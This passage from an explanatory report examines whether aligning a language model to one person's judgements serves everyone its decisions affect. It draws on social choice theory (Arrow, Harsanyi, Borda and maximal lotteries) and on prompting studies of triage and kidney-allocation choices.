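# Does aligning a language model to one person's preferences serve a wider population?

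## What it means to align a model to one person or to many

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act according to what people intend and value. Developers try to align large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely by collecting human judgements. A person compares two answers or decides a sample of cases, and the developer adjusts the model until its choices resemble that person's.

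The judgements used to align a model usually come from far fewer people than its decisions affect. A hospital might align a triage assistant to one experienced doctor's judgement, then use it to order the waiting list for a whole town. *Individual alignment* is how closely the model's choices match one particular person's judgements, here the doctor's. The *population* is everyone the model's decisions affect, including patients who never gave feedback. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) describe a long-standing tension between "local" and "global" alignment, in which a system can follow its operator's instructions faithfully and still work against the interests of society.

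### Steering by example and by training

The lightest way to steer a model is through its prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. This is called *in-context alignment*. The user adds worked cases, or *exemplars*, to the prompt, each with the choice that a particular person or group made, and asks the model to decide new cases the same way. In-context alignment can work well for general good behaviour. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which a few examples in the prompt were enough to make several base models, which had no alignment training, follow instructions.

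Copying one person's contested judgements is harder. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used his own judgement as the standard. He had GPT-4o write 1,800 short patient descriptions, drew 200 pairs from them, and decided which patient in each pair a clinician should see first. He then put his decisions on 100 other pairs into the prompt as an expert's opinion and asked three 2024 models to decide the original 200. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. With the examples, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while Gemini Advanced's fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05. Each model ran only three times, and results varied between runs by about as much as these shifts, so any single number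 deserves little weight. Still, 100 examples of Kohane's decisions did not reliably bring the models closer even to his own judgement.

A language model can fail to learn a person's preferences even when the examples in its prompt contain enough information about them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of moral choices about who should receive a transplant, reports that language models improved little or not at all when the prompt contained 20 of a respondent's own decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted between 76 and 82 per cent of that respondent's choices, depending on the setting.

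*Fine-tuning* goes further and changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out step by step. Annotators read a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons the developer trains a *reward model*, a second model that gives every answer a score r. The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices by the formula

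P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

If one person made all the comparisons, the reward model estimates that person's taste. If many people made them and disagreed, the model still gives each answer a single score, which has to represent everyone. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Training can then magnify a small majority. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted gap in score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised solution, training multiplies the starting probability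 of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 10, the finished model gives A about 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 of the 100 annotators preferred B.

### Three senses of "generalise"

In machine learning, a model generalises when it does well on cases outside its training data. Halpern and colleagues say that a reward model has to generalise to new answers, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users. This report is concerned with the last of these, and the claim that a model generalises from some people to others can mean three different things.

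If the triage assistant copies its doctor well, it might also serve other people in three senses. The *predictive* claim is that it gives the ordering that other doctors, or the patients themselves, would have given. The *average benefit* claim is that people, taken together, do well under its ordering. The *fairness to the worst-off* claim is that whoever ends up with the least still gets a defensible deal.

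Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. An assistant could predict the view of every person in town and still follow the doctor's, because knowing what people think doesn't determine whose view to follow. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, explicitly distinguishes learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Conversely, "first come, first served" might suit a town tolerably well without predicting anyone's judgement about medical need. A rise in the average can also come entirely from people who were already doing well.

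Language models predict some people's values more accurately than others'. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) tested how well models infer one person's values from other statements by the same person, and compared accuracy across demographic groups. Its inequity index is the standard deviation of accuracy between groups, averaged over 13 demographic dimensions. The index ranged from 1.94 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B to 3.24 for Qwen2 72B, with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 3.03. These gaps are modest, though an average over 13 dimensions could hide a large one. *PAFO* (2026) starts from a similar gap in personalised reward models, which fit people with common preferences better than people whose preferences are rare in the training data. A personalised system may therefore serve people with unusual preferences poorly, even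 if it works well for its typical user.

### Four people and three models

In an invented example that shows the differences exactly, four people rate three models from 0 to 10 by how well each model's decisions turn out for them.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Person 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 5.25 | 6 | 5.5 |
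| Lowest rating | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 3.94 | 4.75 | 5.25 |

The same twelve ratings can put X, Y or Z first, depending on whose ratings count and how they are combined. Person 1 rates X well above the others. Choosing for the group requires a *social welfare function*, a rule that combines everyone's individual benefits into one score. The *mean* adds up the ratings and divides by the number of people, and it puts Y first. *Maximin* ranks each model by its lowest rating, and it puts Z first because nobody rates Z below 5.

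The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same towards 1 when one person has everything. For n people with ratings x₁ to xₙ,

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i < j) / (n² × mean)

For model X, the six differences between pairs are 6, 6, 7, 0, 1 and 1. Their sum is 21, so the Gini coefficient is 21 / (16 × 5.25) = 0.25. The coefficient alone is a poor guide for choosing a model because it ignores how much people benefit. If four people all rate a model at 1, its Gini is 0, which means perfect equality. In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying the mean by (1 − G), which rewards a high average and penalizes inequality. Z ranks first on this measure too.

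Something like the "everyone at 1" problem appears in real evaluations. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) scored models on their average alignment with different groups, their alignment with the worst-served group, and a fairness index where higher means more even. On a ranking task, a baseline model that had learned from population-averaged preferences served the groups fairly evenly but rather badly. Its fairness index was 0.83 to 0.89, while its average alignment was only 0.31 to 0.50 and its alignment with the worst-served group was 0.25 to 0.41.

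The choice of measure also matters during training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who learned a separate reward for each party from that party's comparisons and then trained one policy for all of them under a chosen welfare objective. Their utilitarian objective corresponds to the mean and their egalitarian objective to maximin. They also used Nash welfare, which in its basic form multiplies the benefits, so one very low value greatly reduces the product. In the example, the products are 480 for X, 768 for Y and 900 for Z.

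One can also treat alignment to one person as an extreme case of a more general formula. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines the welfare of a deployed model as a weighted sum of what each person gets from it. Alignment to person 1 gives that person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while the plain mean gives each of the four a weight of 0.25. If the other three share the remaining weight equally, X overtakes Y once person 1's weight passes about 0.37, which is closer to equal weighting than one might expect.

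Ordinary RLHF has no explicit weights, but it still combines people's judgements by a definite rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the Bradley–Terry method ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. Suppose the four people compare three answers, X, Y and Z, in pairs. Y ties with X at two votes each and beats Z by three to one, which is enough to rank it first. Person 4, who rates Y at 2, loses out, and a rating of 0 would not have changed the result, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers and not by how much. Impossibility theorems also show that no method of combining orderings without strengths meets every reasonable demand.

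The mean, the minimum and the Gini coefficient all assume that one person's rating of 5 is worth the same as another's, so a person who marks harshly will look badly served under every model. A cautious reader might therefore prefer Pareto improvements, changes that help someone and hurt no one. The example has none. Moving from X to Z would help three people but lower person 1's rating by five points, so a hospital that already used X and insisted on Pareto improvements would keep it. Stańczak and colleagues warn that strict Pareto efficiency can preserve an unequal status quo in this way, with a model that favours the majority because any help for a minority would slightly worsen the majority's results. The hospital example differs in that the rule protects one person over three others.

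Still, a single person's choice is not necessarily bad for the rest. Person 2 would have picked Y, the model with the best mean, and person 4 would have picked Z, the maximin choice. Whether one person's preferences serve the group depends on the person and the measure. Rankings of real models can be just as sensitive to the standard used. Kohane found that a small change in his target preferences considerably changed the order of the models.

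### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*Pluralistic alignment* treats disagreement between people as part of the target, not as noise. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF fits models to an "average" preference, and they formally define three forms of pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate these forms with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

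Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep the present access for cars. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political opinions the public finds acceptable. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues note that a badly chosen range produces false balance. Overton pluralism also requires answers long enough to include several views, so it is a poor fit when the model must simply pick a patient.

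*Steerable pluralism* means the model faithfully reflects a chosen perspective when asked, for instance by prioritizing access for people with limited mobility. In-context alignment with one person's exemplars comes closest to this form. Wu and Bodhwani judge a model by how faithfully it reflects the requested perspective, since it may change its answers on request and still give a stereotype of the group in question.

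A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as the population does. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model should give those answers in the same proportions. This suits a simulated opinion survey, but using such a model to make a decision that binds everyone amounts to holding a lottery. Sorensen and colleagues add that the model reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

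Wu and Bodhwani treat fitting a model to an individual as a related problem, not as a fourth form. Accurately predicting one user's preferences doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements of a population, and a system that matches the population may still suit no particular user. A model can also match the population as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical case, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but a model predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. It correctly predicts an even split overall but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

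## What theory says about choosing for many by the preferences of one

A hospital that builds its triage assistant on one doctor's judgement has chosen a rule for deciding on behalf of a group. Social choice theory studies such rules mathematically. Two of its classic theorems explain why one person's judgement is an attractive basis for a model and why other people might object.

### Arrow's theorem and the dictator

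The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1950, concerns rules that combine everyone's ranking of some options into a single ranking for the group. In the theorem's standard modern form, the rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. The group ranking must be consistent, so if the group puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. Finally, the group's order of A and B may depend only on how people order those two, regardless of how they rank other options. This condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

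Each demand looks modest, but Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite group, only dictatorships meet them all. In a dictatorship, the group's ranking follows one particular person's preferences, whatever the others prefer.

People's preferences are hard to combine because majority votes can form a cycle, even when each person's own ranking is consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank three colours. Ana ranks them red, blue, green. Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

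A model that copied Ana's preferences perfectly would be a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. Its rankings would never form a cycle. It would follow any unanimous preference, because Ana would share it, and adding a new option would never reverse its order of two old ones. But its choices would stay the same even if Bob and Carla both changed their minds about everything.

A dictator in Arrow's technical sense may be kind or well informed, and Ana may want much the same things as Bob and Carla. The theorem concerns who can influence the group's ranking and doesn't address how well the others do under it. Real models also copy a person's preferences imperfectly. Kohane had trouble getting three models to follow his own triage decisions, so a hospital could end up with a dictator's lack of accountability but without the consistency.

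### Harsanyi's theorem and the problem of scale

Arrow's rules use only rankings. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered what follows if we also know people's preferences over gambles, such as whether a patient would prefer guaranteed treatment next week to a 50 per cent chance of treatment today. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

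Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy these axioms, that the group's do as well, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so it allows a dictatorship, in which one person has all the weight. A slightly stronger condition, that the group must favour any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, rules this out. Everyone must then have a positive weight, though it could be tiny.

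A weighted sum also requires an *interpersonal comparison of utility*, a way to judge whether one person's gain is larger than another's. Suppose Ana prefers option X to option Y by 1 unit and Bob prefers Y to X by 2. With equal weights, Y has the higher total. But utility has no natural unit, so we could multiply all of Ana's utilities by 3 without changing her preferences, and X would then have the higher total. One common fix is to put everyone on a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. That gives the same range to a patient who might die and to one who might have a sore knee for another month, which is hard to defend when deciding whom to treat first.

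Some people also reject the assumption that a group should obey the axioms. If two identical patients need the only ventilator, an equally weighted sum gives the same score to tossing a coin and to giving the ventilator to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, an objection the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967.

### When one person is a good proxy

A dictator's choices can still serve other people well if their preferences are similar to the dictator's. A simple statistical model shows how similar they need to be. The model illustrates the idea under convenient assumptions and doesn't estimate anything about a real population.

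Suppose there are m options, and person i's utility from option k is

uᵢₖ = √ρ · cₖ + √(1 − ρ) · pᵢₖ

Here cₖ is a part that everyone shares, such as medical benefit, and pᵢₖ is a part personal to i. All these parts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person's utilities then have the same mean and standard deviation, and the correlation between any two people's utilities is ρ.

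If person A picks their favourite of m options, A gets E[max] on average, the expected value of the largest of m draws, which is about 1.54 when m is 10. An option worth x to A is worth ρx on average to anyone else, so A's pick is worth ρ × E[max] on average to each other person.

Suppose an adviser could see the common part and picked the option where it was highest. That option would be worth √ρ × E[max] to each person on average. In a large population the personal parts cancel out, so no other way of picking gives a higher average benefit. A's pick therefore captures ρ/√ρ, or √ρ, of the attainable average benefit.

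With 10 options and a correlation of 0.3, A gets 1.54 from A's own pick. Other people get 0.46 from that pick and would get 0.84 from the adviser's, so they receive 55 per cent of what was attainable. That share is the same for any number of options, but the absolute loss grows as options are added. With 100 options, other people get 0.75 from A's pick and 1.37 from the adviser's.

The same reasoning applies to a small panel that picks the option with the highest average utility for its members. A panel of k people captures a share of √(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)) for everyone outside it.

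| Correlation ρ | One person | Panel of 5 | Panel of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 60% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 98% | 99% |

At a correlation of 0.3, expanding the panel from one person to five gains more than any further expansion. These figures assume that the panel can report utilities on a common scale and that its members are typical of the population, which real annotators often aren't. They also assume that the model copies the panel's preferences perfectly. If the model's scores correlate with A's utilities at only 0.5, and its errors are unrelated to anyone's tastes, the 55 per cent for one person drops to 27.

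The formula doesn't measure how the worst-off fare. Suppose the population is split into two equal camps, and preferences correlate at 0.9 within a camp and −0.3 between camps. The average correlation is still 0.3, and A's pick still captures 55 per cent of the attainable average. But people in A's camp now get 1.39 each, while those in the other camp get −0.46, which is less than they would get on average from an option picked at random.

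Some people lose out even when there are no camps. In the original version with 10 options, A's pick leaves roughly one person in three worse off than the average option would, and the adviser's pick leaves roughly one in six worse off. The share √ρ is the same whether the losses fall on different people each time or on the same people in every decision.

As with models Y and Z earlier, the choice with the best average may not be the best for the worst-off. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) describe a planner with two patients and one ventilator, which would multiply either patient's chance of survival by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 1.5 and the patients' chances without the ventilator are 20 and 60 per cent. Treating the stronger patient gives the higher average, with chances of 20 and 90 per cent, while treating the weaker one gives the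 higher minimum, with chances of 30 and 60 per cent.

Echenique and colleagues note that medical guidelines tend to favour the average in a crisis and give more priority to the worst-off in normal times. They propose a family of criteria in which the priority given to the worst-off rises with overall welfare. In the simplest version, an allocation with mean m and minimum l scores m / (1 + m − l). This criterion favours the stronger patient in the example above (0.41 against 0.39). If the starting chances were 40 and 50 per cent and the ventilator doubled the recipient's chance, it would favour the weaker one (0.57 against 0.54). A doctor's past decisions may follow either priority, depending on how bad conditions were at the time, and a model that copies them could apply a crisis rule in normal times.

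### Why averaging is not a simple cure

If aligning to one person captures only part of the available benefit, the obvious remedy is to ask many people and average their utilities. Standard RLHF resembles this, but it pools comparisons instead of utilities. In the idealised case described earlier, it ranks answers by their Borda score, so it shares the quirks of other voting rules.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people rank blue first. If green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two. Green is nobody's first choice, but its presence changes the winner, which violates independence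 of irrelevant alternatives.

This matters more for language models than for elections, because language models can produce endless versions of the same answer. If "green" is a paraphrase of "red" that everyone likes slightly less, then adding a near-copy of "red" has turned it from the losing answer into the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies in this way. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that have many others close to them, though someone still has to define what counts as close.

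When preparing the data, many developers reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label, which can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the colour example, blue wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

Ge and colleagues, whose proof Halpern and colleagues summarise, showed that a reward model with a simple linear form can rank answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it can't score each answer independently. It is fitted to match all the comparisons as well as possible overall, and the best overall match may get this comparison wrong. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common.

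Comparisons also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which Harsanyi's sum requires. An even split between two answers can therefore mean that people are nearly indifferent or that two groups hold strong opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to recover the different types of preference in the population, while one is not. Recording who made which choice can therefore matter as much as collecting more choices.

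Several of these troubles disappear with a single annotator. If that person ranks answers consistently, the Borda count reproduces the ranking, and adding near-copies can't change which of two answers comes out ahead. In practice, a dictator is appealing because one person's data contain less disagreement and are therefore easier to fit.

### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda-like rule with *maximal lotteries*, which assign each option a probability instead of picking a single winner. A lottery is maximal if, when one option is drawn from it and another from any rival lottery, at least as many people on average prefer the first option as prefer the second.

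If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so the five people above get blue. Ana, Bob and Carla's circle has no such winner, and the maximal lottery chooses each colour with probability one third. Arrow's original theorem doesn't apply to this method because it returns probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries.

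They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. For the five-person population, standard RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, whereas a method that approximates maximal lotteries trained it to answer blue. For the circular preferences, RLHF produced green every time, and the other method produced each colour about a third of the time. The experiment confirms that the mathematical results hold when a model is trained, but it is little evidence about open-ended conversation because it used one prompt, three one-word answers and simulated people.

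Maximal lotteries also have a welfare guarantee. Halpern and colleagues present results by Gölz and colleagues for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a sharpness η. When η is high, people nearly always choose the answer they prefer, even when the preference is slight, so their choices reveal little about how strong their preferences are. In the worst case, the best attainable average utility is larger than the average utility under standard reward learning by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η. For maximal lotteries, this factor is at most about η/2 when η is large, and no rule can guarantee a smaller factor if each annotator contributes a single comparison.

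Blue is less clearly the right answer for the five people than Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest. They call red counterintuitive because a majority prefers blue. But two of the five rank blue last and nobody ranks red last, so a reader who cares most about the worst-off might well prefer red, the Borda result. Maximal lotteries protect majorities, and in a population with a stable majority they can give the minority nothing.

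### Working with consequences directly

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published in August 2026, starts from how a model's decisions benefit each person and works back to how to train the model. Its main assumption is *linear utility*, which means that every option has measurable features, each person places a fixed value on each feature, and a person's utility from an option is the sum of each feature multiplied by its value.

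In an invented example, patients differ in two ways, the years of life they would gain and the years they have already waited. In the first kind of decision, patient P would gain 5 more years of life than patient Q, but Q has waited 2 years longer. In the second kind, patient R would gain 1 more year than patient S, but S has waited 3 years longer. Person 1 values a year of life gained and a year waited at 1 each. Person 2 values a year waited at 1 but a year of life gained at 0.2. Person 1 prefers P to Q by 3 units, while person 2 prefers Q to P by 1. Both prefer S to R, person 1 by 2 units and person 2 by 2.8.

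If the two kinds of decision are equally common and the model always chooses P and S, then on average the chosen patient gains 1 more year of life and has waited 0.25 years longer than if a coin toss decided. This pair of numbers, (1, 0.25), is the model's *impact*. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the value that person places on the feature. It is 1.25 for person 1 and 0.45 for person 2, so person 2 benefits overall despite losing on one kind of decision.

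The *impact space* is the set of all impacts that some model could achieve. The paper proves that it is a convex shape with flat sides, and that each impact in its interior corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's relevant parameters. A developer can therefore choose an impact first and then find the model that produces it. Maximising a weighted sum of welfare over such a shape is a standard linear programming problem, and limits on harm only cut off part of the shape.

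Suppose the hospital requires that person 2's welfare be at least 0.5. The model can meet this floor with the smallest loss to person 1 by choosing Q over P in 10 per cent of the first kind of decision, which lowers person 1's welfare to 1.10. The paper proves that every such floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects, and none to anyone already above their floor. Here person 2's weight must rise to three times person 1's, at which point P and Q score equally and the model can mix them.

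A floor of 0 means that nobody does worse than under a coin toss, and it is always achievable because the coin toss meets it. Setting the floor as high as possible for everyone gives the maximin rule. The developer can also set a floor for a group by adding up its members' preferences, though one member could still lose badly if the others gained enough. Another variant lets people lose something when the total gain is large enough to justify it.

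The paper also analyses a *random dictatorship*, which draws one person by lot and decides as that person would. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's answers matter only if they are drawn, and then honest answers get them their favourite. But the method ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 people each prefer A by 1 unit and 10 each prefer B by 20. B is better in total by 110 units, but a randomly drawn person picks A nine times out of ten, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. The paper proves that no choice of lottery weights guarantees any fixed share of the attainable welfare, however small, in every population.

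If the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, a model fitted by ordinary RLHF gives each person the same expected welfare as they would get if a random annotator made each decision. When annotators choose without noise and all contribute equally to every question, this is exactly a random dictatorship. On average, then, pooling everyone's comparisons would do no better for the population than aligning the model to one person drawn at random. The result applies to a model that uses the fitted choice probabilities directly, so that a 60:40 split among annotators stays 60:40. Stronger optimisation of the kind described earlier pushes the model towards one side, which helps people who agree with that side and harms those who don't.

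The researchers estimated individual preferences from four sets of real choices and calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose compared with the best possible average. The food data come from 19 people involved with a food-rescue charity, and the chatbot data come from 2,387 annotators. The trolley problems come from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a vehicle should spare. The majority margin is the average gap between the larger and smaller sides of a decision. The last column gives the correlation ρ that would produce the same loss in the normal illustration above.

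| Decisions | Average majority margin | Welfare lost | Equivalent ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 0.71 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% | 0.55 |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 0.48 |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% | 0.34 |

Choosing by the preferences of one randomly drawn person therefore achieves between 58 and 84 per cent of the attainable average, with a higher share where people agree more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree about which features count in a patient's or recipient's favour but differ over how much. In the chatbot and trolley data, they often also disagree about whether a feature counts for or against an option. Each loss is an average over everyone who might be drawn, so choosing by a particular person's preferences could turn out considerably better or worse.

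These figures come from calculations on estimated preferences, not from training a language model. The kidney estimates look the most solid. They predicted 87.8 per cent of choices held back for testing, in a dataset where people contradicted themselves on 6.9 per cent of repeated questions. Allowing for curved preferences improved the fit slightly, but deploying the linear version would have reduced welfare by only 1.1 per cent. The trolley estimates predicted just 60.1 per cent of held-back choices, and by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, they did worse than guessing 50:50 every time. Some of the apparent disagreement in that dataset may therefore be estimation error, which would exaggerate the 41.8 per cent loss.

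Averages again don't show who loses. In the chatbot data, maximising total welfare, RLHF and the random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. When people's choices were nearly free of noise, welfare varied least between people under the random dictatorship, because its lottery gives everyone's view some chance of prevailing. A hospital that picks one doctor at random, once, and uses that doctor's model permanently doesn't get this benefit.

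Harm floors removed the losses below the chosen level but reduced average welfare, and stricter floors reduced it more. Most of the reduction came from accommodating a small number of people whose preferences conflicted strongly with everyone else's welfare. Someone has to decide whether the protection justifies the reduction, and the paper notes that setting the floors and weights gives that person considerable power. Developers who use RLHF already exercise a version of this power when they choose their annotators, since anyone outside the pool gets a weight of zero.

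## Prompting experiments: what exemplars from one person or a group change

Most of the calculations in the previous section assumed that a model copies its chosen person perfectly. The easiest way to try to copy someone is to put exemplars of their decisions in the prompt. A hospital could give its triage assistant one doctor's past decisions and later replace them with another doctor's. If the exemplars work, the model's choices move towards that doctor's, and the theory gives some idea of how everyone else will fare. If they don't, the hospital will be managing its waiting list with a judgement that isn't any particular person's.

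### The Alignment Compliance Index

Kohane's triage study tested exemplars from one clinician, himself. Besides agreement with his own decisions, he wanted to know whether a model gives the same answers when someone asks again. An assistant that agrees with the doctor on 140 of 200 cases is hard to rely on if it is a different 140 each time. His *Alignment Compliance Index*, or ACI, combines the two. To calculate it, a researcher

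1. runs the model several times on the same cases without exemplars;
2. measures how well each run agrees with the target person's decisions, and takes the average, C_before;
3. measures how well each run agrees with every other run, and takes the average, P_before;
4. repeats the whole procedure with exemplars in the prompt, which gives C_after and P_after.

The index is then

ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ(P_after − P_before)

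where λ sets how much consistency counts relative to agreement with the person. Kohane set λ to 1 and used Cohen's kappa throughout, so the index can in theory range from −4 to 4.

In the main test, with 100 exemplars, GPT-4o's agreement with Kohane rose by 0.09 and its consistency rose by 0.33, from −0.14 to 0.19. These gains add up to an ACI of 0.42, nearly four fifths of which came from consistency. The negative starting value is odd, because it means the three runs agreed with each other less often than expected by chance. Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ACIs of −0.34 and −0.37, because both became less consistent and agreed less with Kohane.

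A difference in instructions could also explain part of Claude's decline. Kohane used the public chat versions of the models, and he modified the instructions for Claude because it couldn't produce downloadable files. Only the version without exemplars asked Claude to summarise each patient before deciding. The exemplars may therefore have contributed less to the decline than the index suggests.

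The exemplars also did little on the pairs of patients that a human annotator had marked as hard to decide between, where a person's values should matter most. On these pairs, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.01 to 0.11, while Gemini's fell from 0.06 to −0.02 and Claude's from 0.11 to 0.07. No model scored above 0.11, with or without exemplars.

A model can have a high ACI without having moved closer to the person. In another test, Kohane replaced the exemplars with an instruction to choose whichever patient stood to gain more quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). GPT-4o then gave identical answers in all three runs and had the highest ACI in the study, 1.07, but its agreement with Kohane fell from 0.17 to 0.09. With these figures, the index is positive for any λ above about 0.07. A hospital that wanted the doctor's judgement would do better to look at the change in agreement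 alone and require consistency separately.

Kohane concludes that exemplars worked better than an abstract principle. The comparison is not quite fair, because he never claimed that life years were his own criterion. The decision was about who should see a clinician a day earlier, and he notes that a day's delay rarely changes life expectancy. A fairer test would compare the doctor's cases with a written description of the doctor's actual priorities.

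Even an accurate description might not be enough, since models can apply the same principle in different ways. When Kohane asked the models to explain their decisions, all three cited "favoring the worst-off". For one pair, GPT-4o and Claude used it to justify seeing a breast cancer patient first. Gemini used it to justify choosing the other patient, a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, because that patient was older. Kohane adds that these after-the-fact explanations don't reveal which principles, if any, produced the decisions.

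### Twenty decisions about kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tests on a larger scale whether exemplars transmit a person's values. The data came from 132 people who had each made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers put 20 of a person's choices into the prompt and asked the model to make the other 20 as if it were that person. They also asked for the same predictions without exemplars. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when the only options were the two patients.

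| Model | No exemplars | 20 exemplars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | −2.5 |
| Decision tree fitted to the 20 choices | – | 76.6 | – |
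| Small neural network fitted to the 20 choices | – | 82.4 | – |

With exemplars, the eight language models' average accuracy went from 58.6 to 58.4 per cent. When people could also choose to flip a coin, six of the eight improved with exemplars, but the average gain was only 1.3 points. The best language model reached 54.5 per cent in that setting, compared with 76.1 per cent for the small network.

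The small network had an easier task than the language models in one respect, because it received the few attributes that describe a kidney case, such as age, drinking and number of dependents, as separate inputs. It couldn't read a free-text patient history like the ones Kohane used. But for decisions that a few attributes can describe, a hospital could imitate its doctor much more accurately with a simple statistical model than with any of these prompts.

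If a model agrees with someone 60 per cent of the time after seeing that person's choices, the choices may not be the reason, since GPT-4o agreed that often without seeing any. A claim that exemplars transmit a person's values needs at least a comparison with the same model without them, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* finds that adding exemplars often leaves agreement unchanged or lowers it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newer ones. Later models may therefore use exemplars better, but one encouraging result among eight models is weak evidence for that.

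### Why the order of the models changes

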